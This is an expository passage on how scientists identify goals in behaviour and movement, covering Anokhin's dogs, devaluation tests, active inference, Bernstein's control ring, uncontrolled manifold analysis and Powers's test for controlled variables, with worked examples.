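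Sudakov proposes that anticipatory reinforcement arises only when an individual is aware of which result it will pursue and how. An automatic action involves no anticipatory reinforcement, but the brain still compares its result with the informational component. So, on his theory, a dog that runs to the trough automatically would be just as surprised by meat as a dog that runs there because it wants food, and Anokhin's substitution test could not distinguish the two.

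### Devaluation and contingency tests

Psychologists who study animal learning have tests that can. They start from a definition by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* sets out: a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. For an action a with a single outcome o, and ignoring effort, a simple formula expresses both parts:

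V(a) = [P(o | a) − P(o | not a)] × u(o)

V(a) is what the animal gains by acting. The bracket is how much the action changes the probability of the outcome, and u(o) is how much the animal currently values the outcome. A devaluation test lowers u(o) after training and checks whether the action declines without retraining. A contingency test makes the outcome equally likely with and without the action, so the bracket becomes zero. In a substitution test, neither the bracket nor u(o) changes until after the animal has acted.

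Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type without requiring a press. They then conditioned an aversion to the food that required pressing in the experimental group, and to the other food in the control group. In the final test, pressing the lever produced no food, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within each session.

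The design rules out other explanations. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot account for the difference. Because the lever produced no food during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned separately about the food. A reflex strengthened by past rewards would contain no record of the food, so the aversion could not have weakened it.

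Other animals fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which lever to press at each of two signals. An injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, then taught some of them to reject the sucrose pellets they had worked for. While no pellets arrived, these rats still pressed the correct lever as much as rats without the aversion. Their dislike of the pellets reduced their pressing only once pressing produced pellets again. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reports that behaviour often starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with long practice, in people as well as in rats. The test is still used. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour of drink they had earned by pressing than after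 free access to another flavour.

The contingency test checks whether an animal acts because its action makes a difference. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food just as often when it does not press. If it pressed in order to get food, it should now press less, even though it is as hungry as before. Anokhin's dogs had to be at the trough to eat, but nothing in his account indicates that the bread depended on their running there when the tone sounded. A tone that reliably precedes food can draw an animal towards the place where the food appears, whether or not approaching helps it get the food. The dogs may therefore have learned to expect bread after the tone without learning to run in order to produce it.

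Experimenters could easily add a devaluation test to the two-sided stand. One tone would signal bread on the right and the other meat on the left. After training, the experimenters would feed the dog meat somewhere else and then make it ill, let it taste meat again, and finally sound each tone with both troughs empty. If the dog still ran right but no longer ran left, the value of the expected food was helping to control its running.

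The second taste of meat matters because a change in an outcome's value does not always affect an action at once. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with the order reversed for half of them. After one session in which the rats earned a sugar solution, eight received an injection of lithium chloride immediately, so that they associated the resulting illness with the sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to make the association. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the groups did not differ in the first action. In a further experiment, rats that drank the solution again after the illness, and so learned that they now disliked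 it, also performed the first action less.

Balleine and colleagues argue that the first action depends on the value the animal has learned by consuming the outcome. They attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which signs of food directly encourage behaviour close to the food. If they are right, the devaluation test can miss a goal or wrongly suggest one. A rat may keep working for an outcome because it has not yet discovered that it dislikes it, and a response close to the food may decline even if the animal doesn't know what that response achieves. The run to Anokhin's trough is also a response close to the food, so the test in the stand would be more convincing if the dog first had to do something else, such as press a pedal, to make the food appear.

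The same research complicates Anokhin's appeal to need, because a change of need does not always change behaviour straight away. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that had learned, while hungry, to perform one action for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. When they became thirsty, they performed the action for the sugar solution more often only if they had already drunk the solution while thirsty. Dolan and Dayan describe one exception, in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either plain or salty water. When the rats later lacked salt, those that had earned salty water pressed more, even though the lever now produced nothing. Usually, though, a need affects an action through what the animal has learned about a particular outcome in that state of need. Afferent synthesis, which combines need with memory, could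 accommodate this finding, but Anokhin's theory did not predict it.

### Can a preference be a prediction?

Supporters of active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of perception and action, hold that predictions and preferences are the same kind of thing. In their view, the brain constantly reduces the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory signals, either by changing the predictions or by acting to make them come true. They would say that a hungry rat presses the lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry. If they are right, an acceptor that only predicts could still be a goal.

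As *Active inference* (2019) explains, the agent has no separate reward function. It has prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, P(o), and tries to reach states that produce outcomes matching them. For each plan π, it also predicts a distribution of outcomes, Q(o | π). Leaving aside a further term that favours plans with less ambiguous outcomes, the agent chooses the plan for which Q is closest to P:

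D(π) = Σ Q(o | π) log [Q(o | π) / P(o)]

Suppose a rat's prior gives food a probability of 0.9. If pressing the lever produces food with probability 0.8, D is about 0.04 (using natural logarithms). If waiting produces food with probability 0.1, D is about 1.76, so the rat presses the lever.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state cannot serve as both a belief and a desire. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire should persist until the world fits it. On the predictive account, a person who reaches for a mug predicts that the hand is already holding it. The brain must give this false prediction more weight than the signals from the hand, or it would correct the prediction. But people attend to those signals while they reach, and they adjust when something disturbs the movement. Supporters of the account reply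 that the brain can vary the weights. Yon and colleagues answer that giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence, so a prediction that is working as a desire cannot also track the hand.

The objection works against the claim that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions, which Yon and colleagues quote from Friston and two co-authors. It is weaker against the mathematics, in which P(o) and Q(o | π) are separate distributions. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes the theory as a way to study agency in AI systems, relies on this separation and argues that the theory keeps the traditional distinction between belief and desire. A devaluation test could also distinguish the two distributions, because an aversion to the food would change P(o) but not the rat's knowledge of the lever.

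Anokhin's dogs illustrate why a theory needs to represent both probability and value. A dog that runs left for bread and eagerly eats the meat it finds had given meat a low probability and a high value. Active inference can represent this with a low Q and a high P for meat. Anokhin's acceptor is a single pattern of expected signals, and if that pattern represents bread, it cannot also explain why the dog welcomed the meat.

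## What did Bernstein mean by a model of the required future?

Anokhin's experiments concerned the end of an action, when the dog reaches the trough and finds bread or meat. Bernstein studied movement while it is still under way. He wanted to know how a person gets an arm with many joints to do what a task requires, and this question led him to his own theory of goals.

### The hammer recordings

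Bernstein photographed movements at short, equal intervals. He used the joint positions in successive pictures to calculate how fast each part of the arm moved and how much turning force acted at each joint. Biryukova and Sirotkina (2020) explain in *Forward to Bernstein* that his first paper on hammering, from 1923, was about efficiency. He compared a vertical stroke with one in which the worker also raises the upper arm to the side, and found that the sideways stroke gave the hammerhead more speed with less joint movement.

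The recordings are now better known for what they showed about repeated movements. *Motor Synergies and Their Changes with Practice* (Latash, Jaric and colleagues, 2004) traces this finding to a 1927 paper on professional blacksmiths, who had made the same movement hundreds of times a day for years. The path of the hammer's tip still varied from strike to strike, but less than the paths of the joints in the arm that held it.

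This is surprising because the hammer is at the far end of the arm, where errors from all the joints add up. Suppose an error at the shoulder shifts the hammer's tip by e₁ and an error at the elbow shifts it by e₂, for a total shift of e₁ + e₂. If the two errors were independent, the tip would vary more than it would from either error alone. It can vary less only if errors at the shoulder tend to occur with opposite errors at the elbow. Bernstein concluded that the joints correct each other's errors.

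The recordings do not show how the joints compensate for each other's errors. The brain might sense the shoulder's error and adjust the elbow during the stroke, or it might send commands that already compensate for each other. In either case, the nervous system controls the hammer's path more strictly than the path of any one joint.

### Degrees of freedom

A system's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, so a hinge has one. Bernstein, quoted by Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky in *Neural Control Principles*, counted seven between the shoulder blade and the wrist, and sixteen between the chest and a fingertip. Later researchers counted 244 in the whole body, moved by more than 640 muscles and parts of muscles.

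To grasp a cup, the hand must have the right position and orientation, each of which takes three numbers to describe. Roby-Brami and Goasdoué point out that the arm has at least seven degrees of freedom to meet these six requirements. The arm can therefore reach the same cup in an unlimited number of postures. A person can check this by resting a hand on a table and moving the elbow up and down while the hand stays still. Bernstein defined coordination as "overcoming redundant degrees of freedom of a moving organ", which lets the nervous system control the organ.

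Even one spare degree of freedom allows a lot of variation. Biryukova and her colleagues recorded seven joint angles in people shaping stones with a hammer, from learners to high-level experts. The best experts used the widest variety of joint movements, but they also had the least joint movement that had no effect on the hammerhead, so the variety was not due to carelessness. Researchers have since developed statistical methods for analysing such variation.

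Bernstein called practice "repetition without repetition" because the learner solves the same problem each time with a slightly different movement. He did not think that practice ingrains a fixed pattern of commands.

### Why fixed commands do not give a fixed result

A brain that simply stored the commands for a good hammer blow and replayed them would usually miss, for reasons that Bernstein set out in the 1966 paper that Meijer and Bongaardt introduce and annotate. The turning force T on any part of the arm has three components:

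T = M(E, l, v) + R + X

M is the force from the muscles, R the force from other moving parts of the body, and X the force from outside, such as gravity. M depends on the excitation E from the nerves, the muscle's length l, and the speed v at which that length is changing. *Repetition Without Repetition*, an article on Bernstein for musicians, gives the example of the biceps, which produces a different force from the same nerve signal when the elbow is more bent and the muscle less stretched. The nervous system sets only E directly, so the same E can produce different movements, and different values of E can produce the same movement.

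Bernstein inferred that the nervous system must keep sensing the movement and correcting it. His best evidence came from walking and appeared in a 1936 paper, which Meijer and Wagenaar (1998) introduce and annotate in *Bernstein's Rejection of Braune and Fischer*. He reported that healthy people's legs follow nearly the same path at each step, while the forces differ much more. In patients with tabes dorsalis, a disease that destroys the nerve pathways for the sense of position, the paths differed more than the forces. One would expect these results if healthy people vary the forces to keep the path constant, and need sensory signals to do it.

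The paper states these results briefly and gives no figures for the patients, and Meijer and Wagenaar think that Bernstein's scheme of movement disorders rested more on enthusiasm than on data. Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky add that some of the fine detail in his force curves was probably noise. Later studies confirmed that people without a sense of position struggle to control the forces between the parts of a moving arm, but also showed that the need for correction depends on the task. When experimenters disturbed the signals about muscle length from a cat's ankle, the ankle moved differently only when the cat walked downhill.

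### The control ring

In the 1950s, Bernstein described the smallest set of parts that could make such corrections. He arranged them in a ring:

1. The effector is the muscle, or the limb with its muscles, that does the work.
2. The setting element supplies the required value of whatever the ring controls.
3. The receptor measures the actual value.
4. The comparator finds the difference between the two, including its direction.
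5. The recoder translates this difference into a correction that the muscles can use.
6. The regulator applies the correction to the effector, and the receptor then measures the new value.

Bernstein abbreviated the required value as Sw and the actual value as Iw, from the German *Sollwert* and *Istwert*. The difference is Δw = Iw − Sw.

Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres in front of a person's hand and the reach should take 0.8 seconds. The setting element supplies a required position for each moment of the reach. After 0.2 seconds, someone bumps the arm and slows it down. With invented numbers, the reach might go like this:

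| Time | Required position (Sw) | Actual position (Iw) | Difference (Δw) | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 6 cm | 6 cm | 0 cm | none |
| 0.4 s | 16 cm | 12 cm | −4 cm | push forward harder |
| 0.6 s | 25 cm | 24 cm | −1 cm | push forward slightly harder |
| 0.8 s | 30 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm | none |

The recoder performs the hardest step. It must convert a spatial error, such as "four centimetres short", into a change in excitation, because muscles respond only to excitation. The right change depends on the arm's posture and speed at that moment. Many combinations of joint movements would make up the four centimetres, so the problem of redundant degrees of freedom arises again inside the ring.

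Bernstein described a case in which one part of the ring fails. A doctor blindfolds a patient with tabes dorsalis, lifts the patient's arm and asks them to keep it there. After a minute or two the arm slowly sinks, and the patient is very surprised to see this when the blindfold comes off. The patient still knows where the arm should be (the required value), but the comparator gets no signal of where it is (the actual value), so it cannot detect an error. Sight can partly replace the missing signals when the patient's eyes are open.

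Very fast movements leave little time for this kind of correction. Bernstein and his colleague Popova recorded pianists playing octaves. Biryukova and Sirotkina report that the forces at the elbow and wrist changed independently at slow tempos, but above 400 strokes a minute, or one every 0.15 seconds, the hand moved much like a weight on a spring driven by the forearm. So the nervous system can leave part of a movement to the mechanics of the arm. Bernstein advised pianists not to start learning fast passages by playing them slowly, because the nervous system controls slow and fast playing differently.

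The ring corrects errors but does not explain where the required value comes from. If someone moves the cup five centimetres further away during the reach, the comparator will keep guiding the hand to the old place until the setting element changes the required value. A thermostat likewise keeps a room at 20 degrees without determining that 20 is the right temperature. Animal experiments also suggest that correction can occur without goal-setting. Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky describe cats that can walk on a treadmill and change their gait to suit its speed after surgeons have separated the spinal cord from the brain.

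### A probable future and a required future

Bernstein's later theory was about where required values come from. He called it the physiology of activity, although his colleague Lev Latash thought "initiative" was a better translation of the Russian word *aktivnost*. Whereas Pavlov had studied how animals react to events, Bernstein wanted to explain how they initiate actions.

In the 1966 paper, Bernstein connected the control of action with two ways of modelling the future. The brain extrapolates a probable future and creates goals for achieving a required future. Meijer and Bongaardt report that in 1961 he had concluded that the extrapolation must be probabilistic, because the brain can only estimate from the past and present what will happen next. The required future does not have to be probable. If a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table, its probable future is on the floor and its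 required future is in someone's hand, and this difference gives that person a reason to act.

This distinction helps with a problem in Anokhin's theory. The acceptor is one pattern of expected signals, so it cannot by itself separate what a dog predicts from what it wants. Bernstein put predictions in a model of the probable future and goals in a model of the required future. If a commuter expects a traffic jam but wants to get to work by nine, the jam is part of the first model and arriving by nine is part of the second.

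He also thought that the required future influences an action more than the stimulus does. According to the 1966 paper, a stimulus matters for "its significance for the individual". It is often only a trigger, and spontaneous actions may have no trigger. His editors note that he still thought spontaneous actions had causes. He saw a continuum from reflexes, which depend mostly on outside events, to actions that depend far more on internal meaning.

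The evidence for this view is in Bernstein's main book, *On the Construction of Movement* (1946). He describes a patient with brain damage who could not raise a hand when told to, but raised it easily when asked to take off a hat. Another patient could not draw a circle but could write the letter O. In each case the two movements look almost the same, and the patient's success depended on the task. These are short clinical descriptions, and the tasks differ in other ways too. For instance, taking off a hat is a familiar act that involves an object. The cases show that the brain organises similar movements differently for different tasks, but they don't show that it models the outcome.

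Bernstein's example of a craftsman folding a strip of tin is closer to the idea of a required future. The craftsman may use bare hands or pliers, with or without a vice, and may first fetch a hammer from a drawer. The order and number of steps also vary, but the strip always ends up folded. A stored sequence of movements could not explain this. Something has to stay the same while the steps change, and Bernstein proposed that it is the task.

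He also described skilled movement that had lost its purpose. A patient with senile dementia might knit a technically perfect sock with twelve toes. If each stitch is correct, the patient must still be able to control the needles, but a model of a wearable sock no longer guides the stitches. This suggests that an observer could find many working control rings in a system and still not know whether the system has the larger goal that its movements seem to serve.

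### Bernstein and Anokhin compared

Besides the closed loop and the advance model of a result, the two theories share the idea that the parts of a system can vary while its result stays the same. In another 1966 paper, Bernstein and two co-authors argued that results can stay constant precisely because the means vary. They also used the term "functional system". Latash, Latash and Meijer (1999), who introduce and annotate the paper in *Thirty years later*, suggest that its view that brain function involves the whole brain makes the term superfluous, and that this may have contributed to some estrangement from Anokhin.

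The theories differ in what the brain compares. In Bernstein's ring, the comparator receives two values of the same quantity, such as two positions of the hand, and outputs a difference with a size and a direction. A difference of −4 centimetres, for example, shows which way to move. In Anokhin's theory, the brain compares the whole pattern of signals it expects with the pattern that a completed action produces, and finds either a match or a mismatch. A mismatch, such as a pitcher that feels too light, does not show which way to move.

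The two theories also differ in when the comparison happens. Bernstein's goes on throughout the movement, whereas Anokhin's originally took place when the signals from a result arrived. Anokhin's follower Sudakov later made it continuous, which brought the theories closer together. For Anokhin, the orienting reaction follows a mismatch, while Bernstein listed it among the processes that prepare for an action. These uses are compatible, since the search after one failed attempt comes before the next attempt.

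A thirsty person reaching for a pitcher could use both kinds of comparison. If someone bumps the arm, Bernstein's ring corrects the hand's path, and the person may hardly notice. If the hand arrives where it should but the pitcher is empty, the ring has nothing to correct, and only a comparison with the expected weight reveals the failure. Neither mechanism could replace the other here, so it makes sense to treat Bernstein's ring as part of how an animal carries out a single attempt in Anokhin's cycle.

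Anokhin's and Bernstein's accounts of where goals come from are harder to combine. For Anokhin, the goal comes from the afferent synthesis of need, memory, surroundings and trigger. Bernstein started from a motor problem, a situation that the animal has to change by moving. He wrote that an organism tries to change its environment according to its needs, but he gave needs no definite place in the ring. Anokhin was more specific about what goes into a goal, but neither explained how the brain arrives at one choice.

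### How does the brain choose the required future?

Bernstein began by distinguishing essential variables, which an organism tries to achieve whatever the obstacles, from non-essential ones, which it lets adapt to circumstances. When a person ties a knot, it is essential that the ends of the string cross in the right way, but the size of the loop is usually non-essential.

Bernstein wrote that essential variables are mainly qualitative, but the comparator in his ring subtracts one quantity from another, and he did not resolve this difficulty. The gap between a half-tied knot and a finished one can't be measured in centimetres, for example, and someone tying a knot may have to make the loop bigger before pulling it tight. The ring therefore works best for the variables he considered less important. To apply it to whole tasks, he would have needed a way to measure how far a situation is from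 a qualitatively different one.

Bernstein knew that he had not solved what he called the problem of "displays", meaning the models, projections and images that the brain uses. He thought that probability theory and statistics already covered the non-essential variables, but that the mathematics of the essential ones was only beginning to take shape. He expected topology and set theory to contribute, but admitted that it was difficult to predict which branches of mathematics would form the theory.

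In his last years, Bernstein also worked on how the brain might find a new solution. According to Meijer and Bongaardt, he took up Gelfand and Tsetlin's mathematics of search. A search that only makes small improvements can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than a distant one. On this account, the brain would escape by occasionally making a long, random jump to a different kind of solution and then letting the non-essential variables adjust locally. For example, a hungry dog pushing at a fence might suddenly run to a gap further along it.

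Such a search needs some standard for comparing solutions. Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky list several that later researchers have proposed, including the smoothest movement and the least variation in where it ends. These standards can select a path to the cup, but they cannot explain why the person wants the cup instead of the newspaper beside it. A required future depends on what matters to the animal, which Bernstein's theory takes as given.

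He was also too quick to claim physiological evidence for his models. In the 1966 paper, he wrote that researchers had already described the physiological side of these models under other names, including muscle tone and anticipatory excitation. These processes prepare the body for action but, like the breathing of Shidlovsky's dogs, they are not evidence that the brain represents the result.

### Two modern readings

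Bernstein's idea also appears in English as the "desired future". *Bernstein's "desired future" and physics of human movement* (2015) distinguishes between the computational and physical approaches researchers have used to develop it.

The computational approach uses predictive internal models. A model of this kind takes the present state x of the body and a motor command u, and estimates the next state:

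predicted state = f(x, u)

During the reach for the cup, it might use the hand's position at 0.2 seconds and the commands already sent to predict that the hand will be at 16 centimetres by 0.4 seconds. Signals from the hand take time to reach the brain, so a prediction lets the brain start a correction sooner. But f predicts where a command will take the hand, whether or not the person wants it there. Its prediction corresponds to Bernstein's probable future, and the brain would still need something else to specify the required one.

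The physical approach builds on the idea that the brain sets reference positions for parts of the body. The muscles then respond to the gap between the actual and reference positions, rather like a spring. In a simple version, the force on the hand is F = k(r − x), where r is the reference position, x the actual position and k the stiffness. The brain moves the hand by shifting r, without having to calculate the force for each muscle. Some theorists argue from this that anticipation needs no internal model.

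In this approach, two kinds of preparation reflect the desired future. In an anticipatory postural adjustment, the body changes its posture or forces before the main movement, as Anokhin's dog did when it shifted its weight before lifting a leg. In an anticipatory synergy adjustment, the body changes how stable it keeps some quantity. Before a person quickly changes grip force, for example, the fingers may compensate less for one another's errors, which makes the total force easier to change.

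A reference position resembles Bernstein's required value but can differ from it. Suppose k is 0.5 newtons per centimetre and a load pulls the hand back with a force of 1 newton. If r is 30 centimetres, the hand stops at 28. For the hand to reach the cup at 30 centimetres, the brain has to set r to 32. A researcher who found this value in the nervous system and mistook it for the goal would think the cup was two centimetres farther away than it is.

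Latash and colleagues cite simulations of pointing that favour the physical approach. A model with shifting reference positions and realistic muscles reproduced how variation in the joints changed during the movement, while a competing model that corrects errors in the way that best serves the task did not. But the competing model was linear and the simulations covered only one kind of pointing, so the result counts against that version of the computational approach more than against predictive models in general.

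## Can an observer find the goal from how actions vary?

Bernstein's hammer recordings suggest a way to find out what a skilled movement is for without asking the person or recording from the brain. A skilled worker corrects the errors that would push the hammer off its path and tolerates the rest. The joints should therefore vary much more in ways that leave the path unchanged than in ways that alter it. An observer who measured both kinds of variation could work out what the nervous system controls.

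Bernstein had no sound way to compare how much the worker's joints and the hammer varied. *Use of the Uncontrolled Manifold (UCM) Approach to Understand Motor Variability* (Scholz and Schöner, 2014) points out that joint angles are measured in radians and hammer positions in metres, so their variation cannot be compared directly. *Degree of Freedom problem, synergies, and the uncontrolled manifold* (Schöner) adds that the camera's frame of reference was fixed to the nail, while the worker's starting posture changed from strike to strike. That alone could make the body look more variable than the hammer. The uncontrolled manifold method avoids both problems by dividing the joints' variation into two parts and comparing those parts.

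### Two fingers on a scale

Suppose a person presses on a scale with two fingers and must produce a total force of 10 newtons. (Scholz and Schöner's own example is a rescuer compressing an infant's chest with two fingers, where one finger must ease off if the other presses too hard.) The method has five steps:

1. Describe each trial by its elements, here the forces F₁ and F₂ of the two fingers.
2. Propose a task variable, a quantity that the person may be controlling. Here it is the total, T = F₁ + F₂.
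3. Find the changes that leave the task variable the same. If one finger presses harder by some amount and the other eases off by the same amount, T does not change. All the pairs of forces that add up to 10 form a line, called the uncontrolled manifold because the person has no need to correct movement along it.
4. Subtract the average trial from each trial, and split what remains into a harmless part along the line and a harmful part at right angles to it.
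5. Average the squares of each part over the trials, divide by the number of dimensions that part has, and compare the results.

With invented numbers, five trials might look like this:

| Trial | F₁ | F₂ | Total | Difference (F₁ − F₂) | Harmless part, squared | Harmful part, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.2 | 10.2 | −2.2 | 2.42 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
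| 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | −4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 4.088 | 0.008 |

The first trial differs from the average by (−1, 1.2). This splits into (−1.1, 1.1), which does not change the total, and (0.1, 0.1), which raises it by 0.2. Over all five trials, the harmless variance is about 4.09 and the harmful variance is 0.008, a ratio of 511.

If the fingers' errors were independent and equally large, the ratio would be close to 1. Assuming that the errors also follow a bell curve, a ratio above 6.4 would turn up in only one in twenty sets of five trials. So the numbers are strong evidence that the fingers compensate for each other.

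A rival hypothesis is that the person keeps the difference between the two finger forces constant. The harmless change is then for both fingers to press harder or softer together, so the two variances swap places in the ratio. The ratio falls to 0.008/4.088, or about 0.002, so the hypothesis fails badly. Schöner describes a mechanism that would have produced the opposite result. If the brain sent one shared command to both fingers, noise in the command would make them press harder or softer together, and the total force would vary more than the difference.

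Each part had one dimension here, so dividing by the number of dimensions made no difference, but it does for an arm. Reimann, in *Principles of selective stabilization in high-dimensional state spaces*, counts ten degrees of freedom in the arm, of which the position of a fingertip fixes three. The other seven can vary without moving the fingertip, and random errors of equal size in every direction would put 70 per cent of the variance in those seven even without any control.

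The third step is also harder for an arm, because the postures that keep a fingertip in place form a curved surface. Researchers approximate this surface with a flat one near the average posture. They calculate the rate at which the fingertip moves as each joint angle changes, collect these rates in a table called the Jacobian, J, and look for combinations of small joint changes Δθ that satisfy JΔθ = 0.

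### Standing up from a chair

Reimann describes how Scholz and Schöner first applied the method, in 1999, to people standing up from a chair. Nine healthy adults stood up repeatedly in three conditions: normally, in stiff ski boots that restricted their ankles, and onto a padded block less than eight centimetres wide. The researchers analysed ten trials per condition and described the body's posture using eight angles between its segments and the horizontal. They proposed the positions of the body's centre of mass, the head and the hand as task variables.

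The centre of mass gave the clearest result. The harmless variance per dimension was larger than the harmful variance in every condition and at all three moments analysed, and the difference was significant (F(1,8) = 74.41, p < 0.0001). The ratio of harmless to harmful variance was generally more than twice as high as for the head or the hand. This makes sense, because a person whose centre of mass moves too far from the feet will fall.

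The researchers had expected the narrow block to strengthen control of the centre of mass, but it did not. The hand also passed the test, though more weakly, despite having no role in the task. The researchers suspect that participants controlled their hands because they had been told not to push off from their knees or throw their arms down and back.

After the person had left the seat, the horizontal position of the head passed the test, but its height failed. Near the end of the movement the joints are almost straight, so changing their angles hardly moves the head up or down, and the nervous system has little need to correct such changes. When the researchers treated horizontal position and height as a single task variable, it failed, which hid the control of horizontal position. An observer who tests a slightly wrong variable can therefore miss one that the nervous system does control.

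Reimann also questions the usual statistical test, which assumes a normal distribution that such complicated measures may not have. The thesis proposes a test that starts from one person's data and finds the closest distribution in which the two variances are equal. The test then draws many artificial data sets from that distribution and counts how often their variance ratio is at least as high as the real one. A variant compares two proposed task variables directly, which is more informative than learning that both pass.

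### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The uncontrolled manifold method is usually applied to errors that occur on their own, but the American control theorist William Powers preferred to cause them. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argues that organisms control what they sense and vary their actions as much as necessary to keep it at a required value. Powers calls this value the reference signal and says "purpose" is another name for it. It corresponds to the value the setting element supplies in Bernstein's ring.

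Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, sets out a test for finding what a system controls. In shortened form:

1. Choose a variable and predict how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
2. Apply disturbances of various sizes and directions, and measure how far the variable actually moves.
3. If it moves about as far as predicted, stop, because the system is not controlling it.
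4. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance.
5. Find the sensor through which the system detects the variable, and block it. If the disturbance now has its full effect, the system was controlling the variable.

Powers demonstrated the idea with three cursors on a screen. Each moved under its own slow disturbance, and a single handle affected all three. A person chose one cursor and used the handle to hold it still. If C is that cursor's position, D the disturbance and H the handle's effect, then C = D + H, so holding C at zero requires H = −D. The handle therefore mirrored a disturbance that the person could not see, with a correlation of about 0.995 in magnitude. The handle's correlation with the cursor, which the person was watching, was only about 0.1. An observer looking for the cause of the handle's movements would pick the disturbance and dismiss the cursor as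 irrelevant. But the chosen cursor was obvious from the plots, because the other two wandered.

The test can also measure how strong the control is. In a simple linear loop, a disturbance that would move the variable by d without correction moves it by d/(1 + G), where G is the strength of the correction. Powers estimated G at 30 or more in his experiments, so a push that would have shifted the cursor by 31 millimetres shifted it by about one millimetre or less.

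Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its supply at four pellets a minute and must press ten times for each, so it presses 40 times a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should press 30 times, and if the experimenter adds four, it should stop. The contingency test from animal learning also predicts less pressing when food arrives for free. Powers's theory predicts how much less, but it assumes that the rat wants a fixed rate of food and that the effort of pressing makes no difference.

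Researchers have used the uncontrolled manifold method to analyse how people respond to disturbances. In an experiment described by Scholz and Schöner, people stood on a platform that suddenly moved. Their joints ended up in a different configuration, but most of the change did not shift their centre of mass. The further the platform moved, the bigger the difference between the amount of change that kept the centre of mass in place and the amount that shifted it. This is better evidence of control than natural variation is, because the researchers knew what had disturbed the body and when.

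### Patterns that can mislead

Both methods test only the variables that an observer proposes. Powers noted that his three cursors offered an unlimited number of possible variables. For example, a person could keep two cursors level, keep all three in a straight line, or make one swing slowly from side to side. *PCT and Engineering Control Theory* (Powers, 2003) describes a harder case, a simulation in which each control system keeps its own randomly weighted sum of the same environmental variables near a required value. An observer who saw only those variables could not tell which sum each system was controlling.

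The uncontrolled manifold method can also fail to distinguish one variable from another. Near the average trial of (5, 5), the product of the two finger forces has the same harmless direction as their sum, so the method gives both a ratio of 511. The experimenter could separate them by asking the person to press mainly with one finger. If the average were (3, 7), keeping the sum constant would still require equal and opposite changes, but keeping the product constant would require the second finger's force to change by more than twice as much as the first's.

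The choice of elements also affects the result. The chair experiment used the angle of each body segment to the horizontal, and these angles depend on one another. If the ankle bends by one degree, every segment above it tilts by one degree even if no other joint moves. Scholz and Schöner now recommend joint angles, which can change separately and which the body has sensors for. They also recommend checking whether a high ratio comes from compensation or only from some elements being steadier than others. One way to check is to pair each force of the first finger with the second finger's force from a randomly chosen trial. In the example, this would raise the variance of the total from 0.016 to about 4.1 on average, so the total was steady because of how the forces were paired within trials.

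Even real compensation need not involve control. When a 10-newton weight slides along a light bar resting on two posts, the load shifts from one post to the other, but the two loads always add up to 10 newtons. The uncontrolled manifold method would rate the posts as perfectly controlling the total load. A disturbance exposes the mistake. If someone presses on the bar with an extra 2 newtons, the total rises to 12 and nothing brings it back down.

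A system's response to disturbances can also mislead an observer. Powers imagined pushing a statue that hardly tilts because an iron rod supports its back. The rod opposes the push but senses nothing. His test therefore requires the observer to find a sensor and block it. The uncontrolled manifold method has no such step, so on its own it cannot distinguish control from passive mechanical effects.

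A controlled variable may also be only a means to something else. The rescuer keeps the force on the infant's chest steady to move blood, and would presumably change it if the infant's condition changed. Neither method could reveal this from measurements of the fingers alone. The uncontrolled manifold method does not even establish that 10 newtons is the right force. It measures variation around the average, so a person who pressed with a steady 12 by mistake would get the same score.

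### Correction without a planned movement

Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that the way movements vary is evidence against people planning a movement in detail and then correcting departures from the plan, as Bernstein's theory might suggest they do. If the task is to press with two fingers for a total of 10 newtons, a person who had planned 5 newtons from each would correct a trial of 4 and 6 back towards 5 and 5, even though the total was already right.

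Their alternative is optimal feedback control. The controller repeatedly chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, counting both failure at the task and effort. A simplified, one-step version for the fingers would choose corrections u₁ and u₂ to minimise

(F₁ + u₁ + F₂ + u₂ − 10)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

where r sets the cost of effort. The best correction is the same for both fingers:

u₁ = u₂ = −(F₁ + F₂ − 10)/(2 + r)

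If r is 0.5 and the fingers press with 4 and 6.2 newtons, each finger eases off by 0.08 and the total falls to 10.04. If they press with 4 and 6, the controller does nothing. Todorov and Jordan call this the minimal intervention principle, which means that the controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Other corrections take effort and can also create new errors, because larger muscle commands are noisier.

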